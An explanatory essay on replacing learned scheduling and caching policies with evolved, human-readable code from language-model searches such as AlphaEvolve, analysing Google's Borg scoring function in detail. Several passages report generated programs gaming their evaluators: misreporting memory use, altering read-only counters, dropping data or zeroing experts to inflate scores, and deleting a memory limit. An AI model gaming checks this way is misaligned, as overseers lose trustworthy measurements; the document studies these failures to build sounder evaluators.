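# Running evolved, human-readable heuristics in production instead of learned policies

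## Heuristics, learned policies and evolved code

A heuristic is a rule that gives good decisions quickly without guaranteeing the best one. Large computer systems run on heuristics because they face a constant stream of small decisions and rarely have time to work out the best answer. A data center must assign every incoming job to a machine, a full cache must drop something before it can store anything new, and a compiler must decide which functions to copy into the code that calls them. Engineers have mostly written these rules by hand, though attempts to learn them from data go back at least to the 1990s. Since 2023, engineers have also been able to use a language model to help search for a better rule, which is produced as ordinary source code they can read. An operator who has outgrown the old hand-written rule can therefore replace it with either a trained network or a readable program,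 which are very different to operate.

### One job, three ways to place it

When a job arrives at a data center with a stated need for processor cores and memory, the scheduler has to put it on one of many machines. A poor choice can waste capacity later. If a machine runs out of memory while half its cores are idle, no further job fits on it, and engineers call the idle cores stranded. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's scheduler, Borg, chooses a machine. Borg first lists the machines that have room for the job and meet its hard requirements, then computes a score for each. A scoring function (some papers say "priority function") gives each option a number, and the system picks the option with the highest one. The host system is the program that calls the scoring function and acts on its result, which here is the scheduler.

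Google's Borg once scored machines with Best Fit, a hand-written rule that favors the machine that would have the least spare room after taking the job. Google later replaced it with a rule designed to leave free space in shapes that future jobs can use. The reason for each rule can be explained in a sentence, but the best rule changes with the workload. In *Vulcan*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) ran 17 cache-eviction algorithms on 106 recorded workloads, and no algorithm came first on even half of them.

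A learned policy is a trained model, usually a neural network, that makes the decision itself when the system runs. *DeepPlace* (2019) describes one for this task. Its inputs are the resource use of each job over time, a map of which jobs are on which machines, and the queue of waiting jobs. It is trained by reinforcement learning, in which the scheduler acts and receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to favor actions that led to higher rewards. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018) also uses reinforcement learning. It trains the policy directly instead of first learning to estimate how good each situation is, because a network may be unable to represent the best estimate, and training may then never converge. In both systems, what the network has learned about packing is stored in its weights, and no line of code gives the reason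 for a placement.

An evolved heuristic is source code, like Best Fit, but it is produced by a search in which a language model proposes changes and an automatic test scores them. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that Google has deployed one such function, a few lines of arithmetic on cores and memory, across its whole fleet.

Some schedulers also use a trained model only to estimate a quantity, such as how long a job will run, which an ordinary rule then uses. Ling and colleagues built such a model for virtual machines, the slices of a physical machine that cloud customers rent. It estimates how much longer each virtual machine will run and revises the estimate as time passes. In one group that they plot, a new virtual machine is expected to run for 0.2 days, but one that has already run for a day will run for another four on average. The simplest of their schedulers feeds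 this estimate into Borg's existing scoring function, so the model never picks a machine itself.

*Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a policy from a predictor by whether anything later in the process can undo what the model's output settled. A learned assignment that an optimizer has to keep is a decision, even if it looks like a learned draft schedule that the optimizer may overwrite, which is advice.

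Wrong predictions can still do damage when they are used only as advice. Ling and colleagues consider a model with a 1% chance of mistaking a long-lived virtual machine for a short-lived one. If 70 supposedly short-lived machines are placed on one host, the odds are better than even that at least one of them will tie up the host, possibly for months. Still, a comparison with evolved code depends on whether the learned model is a policy or only gives advice. Evolved code can replace a policy outright, but an evolved scoring function can also work alongside a predictor, and Google reports running both in Borg.

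### How the search works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system that set the pattern. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, runs the same basic loop:

1. Engineers write a complete starting program and mark the part that may change. AlphaEvolve uses two comment lines for this, one above the editable block and one below it, and the code outside them stays as it is.
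2. They write an evaluator, the simulator or benchmark that will score every candidate.
3. The system draws a few earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
4. A language model replies with new code. In AlphaEvolve this is usually an edit: a passage to find in the current program and the text to put in its place.
5. The evaluator runs the resulting program and scores it.
6. The program goes into the database with its score, and the loop returns to the third step.

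The starting program can be as simple as a function that returns a constant. For Borg, Google started from the heuristic already in production. It scored candidates in a simulator, using historical snapshots of Borg's workloads and capacity.

FunSearch's language model stays frozen, so all progress accumulates in the program database, and much of the design is meant to keep that database varied. A search that only reworked its current best program would soon get stuck on one idea, so FunSearch keeps several separate populations, called islands. It periodically deletes the programs on the worst half of the islands and restarts each of those islands from a copy of a top program on a surviving one. A typical prompt contains two programs from one island, the weaker first, followed by only the header of a third version, which prompts the model to continue a series of improving programs.

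When FunSearch picks programs for a prompt, it favors short ones as well as high-scoring ones. Nothing else in the basic loop keeps the code readable, and a search that rewards only the benchmark score can keep adding special cases as long as they raise it. AlphaEvolve users can apply a similar pressure by having a separate language-model call grade each program for simplicity and adding that grade to the scores.

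Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | a single function | an entire code file |
| Length of evolved code | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Evaluating a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | can take hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Language-model samples | millions | thousands |
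| Language models | small, with no benefit from larger ones | the strongest available, with a benefit from them |
| Prompt | earlier solutions only | rich context and feedback |
| Scores to optimize | one | several at once |

Evaluators that need a lot of compute are now practical because the search takes thousands of samples instead of millions. AlphaEvolve can use on the order of 100 compute-hours to test one candidate, which would be too much for a search that tests millions.

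The length of the code matters most in choosing between code and networks. A rule is readable if a competent programmer can follow its steps in the source code, and interpretable if a person can correctly predict and explain its results. Twenty lines of arithmetic may well be both, but several hundred lines of interacting conditions can be readable even though nobody can predict what they will do together with a given input. The Borg function, which an early version of AlphaEvolve found, is short and would have fitted within FunSearch's limits.

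AlphaEvolve does not always produce a heuristic either. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on a year of use, lists both refined storage heuristics for Google's Spanner database and improvements to neural networks. AlphaEvolve raised the success rate of one network, which looks for workable operating plans for electricity grids, from 14% to over 88%, but the system in production there is still a network.

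### What leaves production

Once the search ends, the program can make decisions without the language model, the prompts or the database. Engineers review the best program and build it into the host system. The heavy computation happens at design time. FunSearch's published results took about a million samples each, and a typical run used 15 copies of the language model and 150 evaluators on ordinary processors. Google has sold AlphaEvolve as a cloud service since July 2026, with the same division of work. The customer supplies the starting program and the evaluator. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, quote Dmitrii Batkovich of the software company JetBrains: "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

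Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* that the intelligence in a system could move from its rules or a network's weights to the process that generates the rules. Their prototype, PolicySmith, wrote and tested 500 candidate rules offline for each cache workload. They also consider distribution shift, which occurs when a rule's inputs differ from those it was evolved or trained on. A monitor could detect the shift and start a new search while the old heuristic keeps running at reduced quality. A more cautious operator would switch during the search to a fallback, a simpler rule that takes over when the main one fails or looks unreliable.

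Running evolved code instead of a learned policy removes only the policy's network and whatever the network needs to run. Both approaches have a design time, since engineers can also train a policy in advance and ship only the finished network. Neither approach calls a language model for each placement.

Writers on AI safety had argued for a similar division of labor before FunSearch appeared, with far more powerful systems in mind. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes the interpretability researcher's idea of using machine learning as a microscope. Researchers would train a model to predict data, inspect it to find out what it has learned, and use that knowledge to guide their own actions, instead of training a system to act. Hubinger's later *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) adds that researchers must use the same inspection tools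 to confirm that the model is only predicting and not performing some optimization of its own.

Olah largely accepts the objection that microscopes will lose to systems that act. Hubinger adds that a microscope doesn't help with low-level decisions that are too numerous to pay people to make. Job scheduling fits that description. But he says the knowledge gained from a microscope could let people safely build other systems to handle such tasks. An evolved heuristic is close to being such a system.

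Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want AI to discover algorithms and then write them out as conventional code, with a machine-checkable proof that the code meets its specification. Only the code would run. They expect no loss of performance, because they attribute neural networks' success to the way they learn: "The black box helps for learning, not for execution." Gradients show how to adjust every weight during training, whereas a search through all possible programs has no such guide. Once trained, a network is just one of many ways to execute a computation.

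This is plausible for a rule with a handful of inputs. As a general claim, it assumes that whatever a network has learned can be written as workable code and that someone can extract it. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves grant that machine-learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code. Olah thinks a faithful translation of a network into code is possible but might be as large as the Linux kernel. Code of that size would be readable but, for most purposes, not interpretable.

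Evolved heuristics also fall short of both proposals. Nobody looks inside the language model; engineers trust the programs it writes if they score well and survive review. Evolved programs also usually come with a benchmark score rather than a proof. Benchmarks and tests can miss errors, as the *Vulcan* experiments show. Dwivedula and colleagues let a language model write cache-eviction code with few restrictions. Several of the resulting programs, including the best-scoring one, reported 16 bytes of bookkeeping data per object while using up to 40. The simulator therefore admitted more objects than the cache could hold, which raised the scores. In a separate set of ten runs with a coding agent, one program contained a memory bug that testing never triggered.

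Their remedy is a restricted language with no pointers, recursion or unbounded loops, in which every well-formed program provably finishes and has no memory errors. The guarantee does not cover whether the program evicts the right objects.

### The advantages claimed for code

The argument for using evolved code in production comes largely from a few sentences by the people who built it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call decision procedures in a standard programming language "crucially easier to deploy" than neural networks, which typically need specialized hardware and are notoriously hard to verify against a specification. In *FunSearch*, the announcement for general readers, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) describe code that "can be easily inspected and deployed", but grant that neural networks have also proved effective at such problems.

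Novikov and colleagues write that Google preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning for Borg because the code gave "better performance" and "clear advantages in interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment". Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), repeats the four operational advantages and attributes them to "human-readable code", but makes a weaker claim about performance, calling it "strong" rather than "better".

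These claims are separate and need different evidence. Better performance means a higher score than a network gets on the same task, but the white paper's account of the scheduler gives no figure for the reinforcement-learning alternative. Interpretability here means that a person can correctly predict the function's choices, which short source code alone does not guarantee. Debuggability is how quickly an engineer can trace a bad placement to its cause and correct it. Predictability means knowing before release what the rule will do, including on inputs unlike those in the simulator.

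Ease of deployment looks like the safest of the five claims, but Google also runs the lifetime model of Ling and colleagues inside Borg. That model is a set of decision trees and only makes predictions, so it does not refute the claim about deep networks. It does show that a trained rule can be practical to ship with a scheduler.

Some of the credit may belong to the system around the code. Borg's evolved function ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, and a neural network in its place would have the same protection.

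## How the host system limits what a rule can do

A scoring function only receives some facts about a job and a machine and returns a number. The scheduler does everything else, so the function cannot cause many kinds of placement error, whether it is a few lines of arithmetic or a neural network.

### Filtering before ranking

Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across a cluster of machines, has a typical scheduler. According to Kubernetes' *Scheduling Framework*, the project's documentation, replaceable pieces of code called plugins handle the steps of a placement:

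1. Filter plugins rule out the machines that cannot run the job.
2. Scoring plugins give each remaining machine a whole number within a fixed range.
3. The scheduler combines the scores, using weights that the operator has set, and ranks the machines.
4. It reserves room on the chosen machine, so that no other job can take it in the meantime.
5. Further plugins can approve, delay or refuse the placement before the scheduler carries it out.

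If a step fails, the scheduler releases any reservation and puts the job back in the queue.

Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 GB of memory. Machine A has 2 cores and 64 GB free, machine B has 4 cores and 16 GB, and machine C has 32 cores and 256 GB. The filter removes A because it has too few cores. Best Fit would choose B, which the job fills exactly. If a sign error made the function rank the loosest fit highest, the job would go to C and break up a large block of free space, but it would still run. Even a function that returned random numbers could only send the job to B or C.

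For each job, the scheduler scores the machines that pass its filter and picks the one with the highest score. Because it picks only from these machines, its choice is valid whatever scoring function it uses. Borg's filter protects Google's evolved function in this way. A compiler does something similar when it checks that a change to a program is legal before a rule decides whether the change is worthwhile.

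The argument holds only if the filter checks everything that matters. If a job needs a particular kind of disk and nobody wrote a check for it, the ranking can send the job to a machine without that disk. The scoring function also has to finish running and return a usable number.

A series of valid decisions can still lead to a bad outcome. For example, if two machines have 8 free cores each and a rule places one 4-core job on each, both placements are valid, but an 8-core job no longer fits on either machine.

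### Valid, safe and good

Validity, execution safety and performance are separate guarantees. A decision is valid if the host system can carry it out. A rule has execution safety if its code finishes without crashing, looping forever or accessing memory it shouldn't. Performance is how good the decisions are. The filter guarantees only validity. If a scoring function gets stuck in an endless loop, it never picks an invalid machine, but it never picks a valid one either, so the job waits.

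The Linux kernel lets users replace the rule that assigns running programs to processors, so it needs protection against invalid choices and faulty code. The replacement is a BPF program, a small program that the kernel can load while running, once an automatic verifier has checked the code. According to the kernel's *Extensible Scheduler Class* documentation, if the replacement picks a processor that a task may not use, the kernel ignores the choice and finds another. If the kernel detects an error, or a task that is ready to run gets stuck, it ejects the replacement and returns every task to the default scheduler. The documentation guarantees the system's integrity "no matter what the BPF scheduler does", but not its speed.

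Code that is safe to run can still perform very badly. Dwivedula and colleagues used their PolicySmith prototype to write kernel rules for congestion control, which limit how much data a computer has in transit over a network. Of 100 candidates, 63 passed the kernel's verifier at the first attempt, and another 19 compiled after the language model received the error messages. The most common faults were floating-point arithmetic, which the kernel does not allow, and missing checks for division by zero. The candidates that compiled were safe to run, but on the same emulated link they used between 23% and 98% of the bandwidth, with average queueing delays of 2 to 40 milliseconds.

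### A neural network in the same place

The argument about F(j) holds for any s that returns a number for each machine, so even a neural network with random weights would place every job validly.

Builders of learned policies already rely on interfaces like this. *Cold-RL* (Gupta and Bhayani, 2025) uses a neural network to decide what the web server NGINX evicts from its cache. When the cache needs room, the system gives the network six facts about each of the K least recently requested objects, including its age, size and number of hits. The network chooses which to evict only from these K objects, so even a bad choice cannot remove an object requested a moment ago unless the cache is nearly empty.

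A network may be easier to run safely than a rule written in unrestricted code. An ordinary trained feed-forward network performs a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, with no pointers to misuse and no loop that might fail to end. The library that runs it can have bugs, and the answer can come too late, but the network cannot overwrite the scheduler's records the way unrestricted code can.

The interface stops an evolved heuristic from putting a job on a full machine, so an engineer can predict this without reading the rule. Readability can only help the engineer predict which valid option the rule will choose.

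### How much should the model write?

An interface can also be too narrow. Dwivedula and colleagues tested this in *Vulcan* by having a language model write cache-eviction rules with different amounts of freedom. They compared the results with two old rules, FIFO (first in, first out), which evicts the object that entered the cache earliest, and LRU (least recently used), which evicts the one that has gone longest without a request. The miss ratio is the share of requests that are for objects not in the cache. A rule that misses 45% of requests when FIFO misses 50% reduces the miss ratio by 10% relative to FIFO.

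With full freedom, the model wrote the whole policy, including the code that tracks objects. Besides the false memory reports and the untriggered memory bug already described, four of the ten programs from a coding agent changed internal counters they were only supposed to read. In the narrow version, LRU or FIFO picked eight candidates and the model's function chose one of them. This narrow design follows *HALP* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which combined a learned model with a heuristic for YouTube's cache.

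| What the language model wrote | Errors | Improvement over FIFO on ten workloads |
|---|---|---|
| Whole policy, in an evolutionary search | False memory reports, including in the best program | 1.2–13.66%, after manual repair |
| Whole policy, with a coding agent | Changed read-only counters; one memory bug | 0.2–23% for the best of ten |
| Choice among eight LRU candidates | No execution errors | 0.05–7.76% |
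| Choice among eight FIFO candidates | No execution errors | 0.01–0.19% |
| Nothing (plain LRU) | | 0.04–7.53% |

An appendix to the same paper gives different figures for the two unrestricted searches, so the gains in the first two rows are only approximate. It is clearer that the search in the narrow version made almost no difference to LRU.

But the narrow version both removed the model's function's access to the cache's internal state and limited it to a shortlist of eight objects. Removing the access is enough to explain why the errors disappeared. The shortlist probably caused most of the performance loss, because if LRU was about to evict all eight candidates anyway, choosing among them makes little difference. A scheduler's feasibility filter doesn't cause this kind of loss, since it removes only machines that could not have run the job. But a cache can usually evict any object, so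 a shortlist removes valid and perhaps better options.

The experiments used Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have overtaken it, so error rates may be lower today, but tests that never run some of the code will still miss any errors there.

### Vulcan's interface

Vulcan also bars the rule from touching internal state, but it doesn't use a shortlist. Engineers still decide when the rule runs, collect the raw measurements and write the code that acts on a decision. The language model writes one of two kinds of function. A VALUE function takes the state of the system and returns one number, such as how many copies of a service to run. A RANK function scores each option, such as every object in a cache, so that the host system can sort them.

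The function is stateless, meaning it keeps no memory between calls, so it can't by itself track the averages or trends that many good heuristics depend on. Vulcan therefore supplies ready-made modules, called listeners, that keep these statistics up to date. The model specifies which listeners to attach to which measurements, and its function reads a moving average or a percentile from them. Engineers need to check each listener only once.

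The model writes the function in the restricted language Anvil. A compiler rejects any program that contains a forbidden construct and translates the others into C. Compilation takes under a second and adds no overhead when the rule runs. A program that the compiler accepts has no memory errors, always finishes, and never uses a growing amount of memory over time.

These guarantees hold only if the listeners and other outside functions that the program calls have the same properties. They also do not cover division by zero, a common fault among the PolicySmith candidates. With floating-point numbers, such a division usually returns infinity or "not a number" instead of crashing, so the host system has to handle those values as scores.

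The restrictions did little to reduce performance in the cloud-scheduling tests. One task was to finish a job by a deadline while making as much use as possible of spot instances, which are cheap machines that the cloud provider can take back at any time. Vulcan's rule saved an average of $7.12 per job compared with a simple greedy rule. That was about 4.9 times the savings of the best published hand-written rule, and 1.7 times those of a rule from an equally long search without restrictions. When the scheduler could also choose among regions, Vulcan saved about 7% less than the unrestricted search.

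Results for caches were more mixed. Dwivedula and colleagues evolved a separate rule for each of 32 combinations of workload, cache size and object size. The rules beat all nine established algorithms in two combinations and ranked in the top three in 13.

Anvil guarantees that a rule will finish, but not that it will finish quickly, and the rules were also not especially fast. On average, simulations took 13.4 times as long with the rules as with FIFO. The figure was 3.9 times for GDSF, a strong hand-written algorithm, and 14.4 times for 3L-Cache, a learned one.

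### What the evaluator has to catch

Evidence that a rule performs well has to come from the evaluator, because neither a filter nor a safe language can provide it. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider what makes an evaluator good enough. They ran searches on 11 systems problems, mainly with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. They think such problems suit automated search because the results are easy to check. Researchers can measure a candidate by running it on recorded workloads, and they can easily tell whether a load balancer has scheduled every task.

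The method is recommended for problems where the code to change is small and separate from the rest, it is clear which of two solutions is better, and each test requires few resources. Schedulers and caches meet these conditions, but a protocol that many machines must follow together does not, because its parts interact in ways that are hard for the model to handle.

A check may be easy to write, but somebody has to think of it first. The follow-up study, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes a search for a way to spread the load of a large AI model, made up of many sub-networks called experts, across graphics processors. One program balanced the load very well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, and the researchers then added a requirement that every expert have at least one copy. On another task, sending data to several cloud regions cheaply, a program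 cut costs 90% by leaving out some of the data.

A program that runs and gets a high score for an invalid answer is more dangerous than one that crashes, because the next round of programs is based on it. The evaluator automatically catches programs that will not run or that exceed their resource limits, which Cheng and colleagues estimate were about a third of the failures in their first study.

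The interface can block some of these exploits in advance. In one search that could rewrite a whole file, a program deleted the variable that held the processors' memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. It could not have done this if the limit had been outside the editable block. Cheng and colleagues therefore advise starting with small edits to a marked block, and showing the language model little more than the header of the function it must write and a few helper functions. In one of their tasks, showing the model the simulator's internals also wasted effort, because it kept adjusting details unrelated to the algorithm.

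Cheng and colleagues say a simulator should reproduce the behavior that matters to the problem, which depends partly on which solutions the search might try. A simulator that was accurate enough for comparing hand-written rules may be too crude for an automated search, which can reach situations that no engineer had considered.

The workloads have to vary as well. In the spot-instance task, rules evolved on a single pattern of availability did worse on other patterns. Cheng and colleagues recommend tests designed to break the rule, a separate set of workloads for validation, and a penalty for long programs. They also suggest testing in stages, from a rough cost model through more detailed simulators to the real system.

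Nearly all of this advice would also apply to a neural network. A policy trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator would earn the same reward for leaving out the data.

### What readability adds

Readable source can tell an engineer which of the valid options a rule will prefer. One of Vulcan's rules decides which blocks of memory, called pages, to move from slow memory to fast memory. It uses two running averages of how often programs access a page: *fast*, which follows the latest measurements closely, and *slow*, which changes more gradually. The page's score is

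fast × (1 + 0.55 × min(fast / slow, 2.5))

except that the ratio counts as 1 when *slow* is close to zero. The part in the outer brackets can never be less than 1 or more than 2.375. So if the *fast* average of one page is more than 2.375 times that of another, the first page always ranks higher, whatever the trend in either. This holds for every possible input, including those that never came up in testing. For a network, an engineer would need a verification tool to be equally sure, although with only two inputs a plot of its output would come close.

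Reading a program's code also reveals faults that raise its score. Dwivedula and colleagues found the false memory reports in their cache programs by inspecting the code, then corrected them by hand and kept the rest of each program. If a network had learned to exploit a gap in the simulator, they could have closed the gap and retrained the network, but they could not have removed only the part that exploited it.

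Dwivedula and colleagues built the safety checks into Anvil because they consider manual review impractical when a search produces many rules. They also say the interface makes the rules more predictable, since every rule has a known form and uses a known set of measurements.

How much a reviewer can learn from the code depends on its length, which depends partly on the interface. In *Let the Barbarians In*, the evolved programs averaged 289 lines when Gemini 3 wrote them and 461 when GPT-5 did. Listeners did the bookkeeping for two of Vulcan's cache rules, which were 29 and 50 lines long.

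## Google's evolved scheduling function, line by line

The scoring function that AlphaEvolve found for Borg takes four numbers, stores nothing between calls and is short enough that Novikov and colleagues print it in full. Readers without access to Google's data centers can therefore work out how it ranks machines.

### Packing two resources at once

Borg runs the full range of Google's software, from Gmail and web search to batch jobs that finish in seconds. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) says that Borg manages machines in groups called cells, and that the median cell has about 10,000 machines. Users specify how many cores and how much memory a job needs separately, rather than choosing from standard sizes. The amount of memory needed per core varies widely between jobs, and the space left over on the machines is just as varied.

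Computer scientists call this problem vector bin packing. The machines are bins, the jobs are items, and each item has a size in every resource. If cores were the only resource, only the size of the gap left on a machine would matter, but with two resources the gap's proportions matter too.

Suppose machine A has 8 cores and 32 GB of memory free, and machine B has 8 cores and 16 GB. Four large jobs need 2 cores and 8 GB each, and four small jobs need 2 cores and 4 GB each. All eight fit if the large jobs go to A and the small ones to B. But if one large job goes to B, only seven fit. The last small job needs 2 cores and 4 GB, and that much is still free, but the cores are stranded on B and the memory is stranded on A.

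Google's engineers had worked on this problem by hand for years. According to Verma and colleagues, Borg's original rule spread jobs across all the machines, which they sometimes call "worst fit". This left room on every machine for sudden load, but it broke up the large gaps that large jobs need. Best Fit keeps some machines empty for large jobs, but its tight packing causes trouble when someone underestimates what a job will use. By 2015 Borg had a hybrid rule that aimed to reduce stranding and packed Google's workloads about 3–5% more efficiently than Best Fit. Novikov and colleagues do not describe the production rule that AlphaEvolve started from, so it is unclear whether it was this hybrid.

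### The formula

For each machine that has passed Borg's filter, the evolved function first computes two ratios:

x = cores requested / cores free

y = memory requested / memory free

It then returns

score = −(x + y + y/x + x/y)

Because of the minus sign, the best machine is the one with the smallest sum in the brackets. The first half of the sum, x + y, is small when the job would use little of the machine's free space. The second half, y/x + x/y, is small when the job needs memory and cores in a similar ratio to what the machine has free. Here y/x is the job's memory per core divided by the machine's free memory per free core, and x/y is the inverse.

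Here is how the function ranks four machines for a job that needs 2 cores and 8 GB, or 4 GB per core:

| Free cores, free memory | Free memory per core | x + y | y/x + x/y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cores, 32 GB | 4 GB | 0.5 | 2 | −2.5 |
| 10 cores, 20 GB | 2 GB | 0.6 | 2.5 | −3.1 |
| 4 cores, 32 GB | 8 GB | 0.75 | 2.5 | −3.25 |
| 2 cores, 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 | 2 | −4 |

The top-ranked machine has plenty of room, and its free CPU and memory are in the same ratio as the job's requirements. The machine that the job would fill exactly ranks last, although Best Fit would rank it first. Among machines with the job's ratio, the evolved function always picks the one with the most room, as "worst fit" does.

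The white paper does not explain why avoiding exact fits should reduce stranding, and the reason is not obvious. A reader can see from the code that the function avoids exact fits, but the reason this helps must lie in Google's mix of jobs or in the rest of the scheduler, neither of which is in the code.

### What follows from the algebra

Novikov and colleagues publish a heat map of the function but no mathematical analysis. The results below come from working through the printed formula by hand. They assume the job fits, so x and y are both greater than 0 and at most 1.

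Let r = x/y. Then the second half of the sum is r + 1/r. Since (r − 1)² is never negative, r² + 1 is at least 2r, and dividing by r gives r + 1/r ≥ 2. The two sides are equal only when r = 1, meaning the machine's free CPU and memory are in the same ratio as the job's requirements. Every machine therefore scores below −2, and one that matches the job's ratio exactly scores at least −4.

This limits how much mismatch extra room can offset. Solving r + 1/r = 4 gives r = 2 + √3, or about 3.73. If one of the two ratios is at least 3.73 times the other, the mismatch terms alone total at least 4, and x + y adds to that. Such a machine ranks below every perfectly proportioned machine, even one with very little room. For the job in the table, this rules out any machine with more than about 14.9 GB or less than about 1.07 GB free per core, as long as some other machine has exactly 4 GB per core. With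 a smaller mismatch, a machine with enough room can still rank above the exact fit, as two in the table do.

Extra free memory can also lower a machine's score. For a given x, the score is highest when y = x/√(1 + x), which is slightly less than x. For the job in the table, a machine with 8 free cores would score highest with about 36 GB free, and each additional gigabyte would lower the score. This makes sense as a way to reduce stranding, because the extra memory would be more useful to a job that needs more memory per core.

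Finally, swapping x and y leaves the score unchanged, so a mismatch in favor of cores scores the same as an equal mismatch in favor of memory, even if one resource is much more expensive to waste than the other. An operator with costly memory could see this in the source and add a weight.

These results hold for every job and machine that meet the assumption, and we can know this without testing. They are good evidence for Google's claim that the function is predictable. But it is predictable partly because it has so few inputs. A heat map of a neural network that received only x and y would be almost as informative, though it would not show which number to change.

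### The same eight jobs in three orders

A proof about one decision does not settle how well a series of decisions turns out. The eight jobs and two machines from the stranding example are few enough to follow by hand. If each rule alone decides every placement, this is how many jobs each one manages to place:

| Order of arrival | Best Fit | Evolved function |
|---|---|---|
| Large and small in turn, starting with a large one | 7 | 8 |
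| Four large, then four small | 6 | 7 |
| Four small, then four large | 8 | 7 |

When the large jobs come first, Best Fit sends two of them to B, because B would have less room left over. That uses up B's memory and strands four cores. The evolved function correctly sends the first three large jobs to A. The fourth would fit A exactly, but that scores −4 and B scores −3.25, so the job goes to B and one small job has no place to run.

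Best Fit does better when the small jobs come first, because it packs all four onto B and leaves A untouched for the large ones. The evolved function sends the third small job to A because B has become too full and scores −3, against −2.875 for A.

This example is too small to be evidence about a data center, but it does show that the better rule depends on which jobs arrive and when. *Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement* (2026) gives a larger example. It compares rules that do not know how long each virtual machine will run. On real placement data, First Fit, which picks the first machine in a fixed order that has room, did best on average, with Best Fit close behind. A rule that had come first in earlier studies, which used random job sizes and durations, did not do as well on the real data.

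### What the formula needs from other code

The formula divides by zero if a job requests none of one resource. For example, if it requests no memory, y is 0 and x/y is undefined. The printed function is in Python, where this normally stops the program with an error. Verma and colleagues say that all of Borg's components are written in C++, where floating-point division by zero usually returns infinity. Every machine would then score minus infinity, and the function could not rank them. The printed lines don't check for this case, though Borg may well set a minimum request or handle such jobs separately.

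The proofs also depend on which resources count as free. Borg can evict a low-priority job to make room for a more important one, so its filter counts the resources of such jobs as available. If the scoring function uses the same count, x and y never exceed 1. If it counts only idle resources, x and y can exceed 1, and a perfectly proportioned machine could score below −4. The white paper says only that the function receives the machine's CPU and memory "availability". Anyone who wanted to rely on the 3.73 limit would have to look up the definition in Borg's code.

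The names `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual` are misleading. A residual is normally what remains after something has been taken away, but here each ratio is the share of the machine's free CPU or memory that the job would take. A reader who trusted the names would conclude that the function rewards small leftovers and packs machines tightly, like Best Fit, when it does nearly the opposite. The axes of the heat map have the same labels. The mistake is easy to catch here because the definitions are right above the formula, but a reviewer could easily miss it in a program of several hundred lines, where a definition may be far from the code that uses it.

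### From the simulator to the fleet

After the search, Google's engineers tested the function on recent workloads and capacity data that AlphaEvolve had not seen. It beat the production rule there too, and they rolled it out to the whole fleet. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator's results and showed that the function recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. When Novikov and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, the function had been in production for over a year.

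In a cell of 10,000 equal machines, 0.7% is equivalent to 70 machines. Google gets this small percentage of a very large fleet from a few arithmetic operations per machine scored.

The agreement between simulator and fleet is also evidence that the evaluator was accurate, because an automated search tends to exploit a simulator's mistakes. Google had long used such tools. Verma and colleagues describe one, Fauxmaster, which contains a complete copy of the production code for Borg's central controller and can start from a real cell's saved state. Engineers use it to step through past decisions when something has gone wrong. Novikov and colleagues do not say whether AlphaEvolve used Fauxmaster or another simulator. Engineers could replay a neural network's bad placement in such a tool equally well, so this part of the function's debuggability comes from Borg.

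The 0.7% is an average, and Google has not published its spread or how it was measured. Some cells may have gained much more than others, and some may have lost. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a large average gain included losses. The researchers had a language model write rules for admitting requests to a batch on a graphics processor, and tested them on recorded request streams from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Rules evolved for the best average gain over first-come, first-served were 29.8% better on average, but worse on 7.5% of the streams. On the worst 5% of streams, they were 9.2% worse on average. Most of the losses were on short streams, because the rules turned away low-value requests to wait for better ones, and the stream ended before those arrived.

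To fix this, Karimi and colleagues change the score that guides the search. They run the old and new rules on the same workloads, take the 5% where the new rule compares worst, and score the new rule by its average performance relative to the old rule on those. The resulting admission rules were only 12.3% better on average, but they did worse than first-come, first-served on fewer than 0.01% of streams.

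Their results for packing virtual machines are more reassuring about Borg, since that task is closer to Borg's. Even the rules evolved for average performance improved on the old rule over the worst 5% of inputs. Changing the objective increased that improvement by 25% and the average improvement by 14%. Google could settle the question for Borg by publishing the gain or loss for each cell.

### The choice over reinforcement learning

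Google said it preferred the evolved function to deep reinforcement learning because the function performed better and was easier to operate. Novikov and colleagues give no figures for the comparison and do not describe the learned policy, so nobody outside Google can tell how large it was, what inputs it had or how much effort went into training it.

Google had tried the learned approach. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) describes experimental trials in which AlphaZero, a reinforcement-learning system best known for playing chess and Go, managed workloads in Borg. It cut the proportion of underused hardware by up to 19%. It is unclear whether this was the approach that AlphaEvolve later outperformed.

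The 19% and 0.7% figures don't show which method packs better, because they measure different things. The 19% is a reduction in underused hardware, while the 0.7% is a share of the whole fleet. If 3.7% of the hardware had been underused, a 19% cut would also have recovered 0.7% of the total. The 19% is also a best case from trials, whereas the 0.7% is an average from production.

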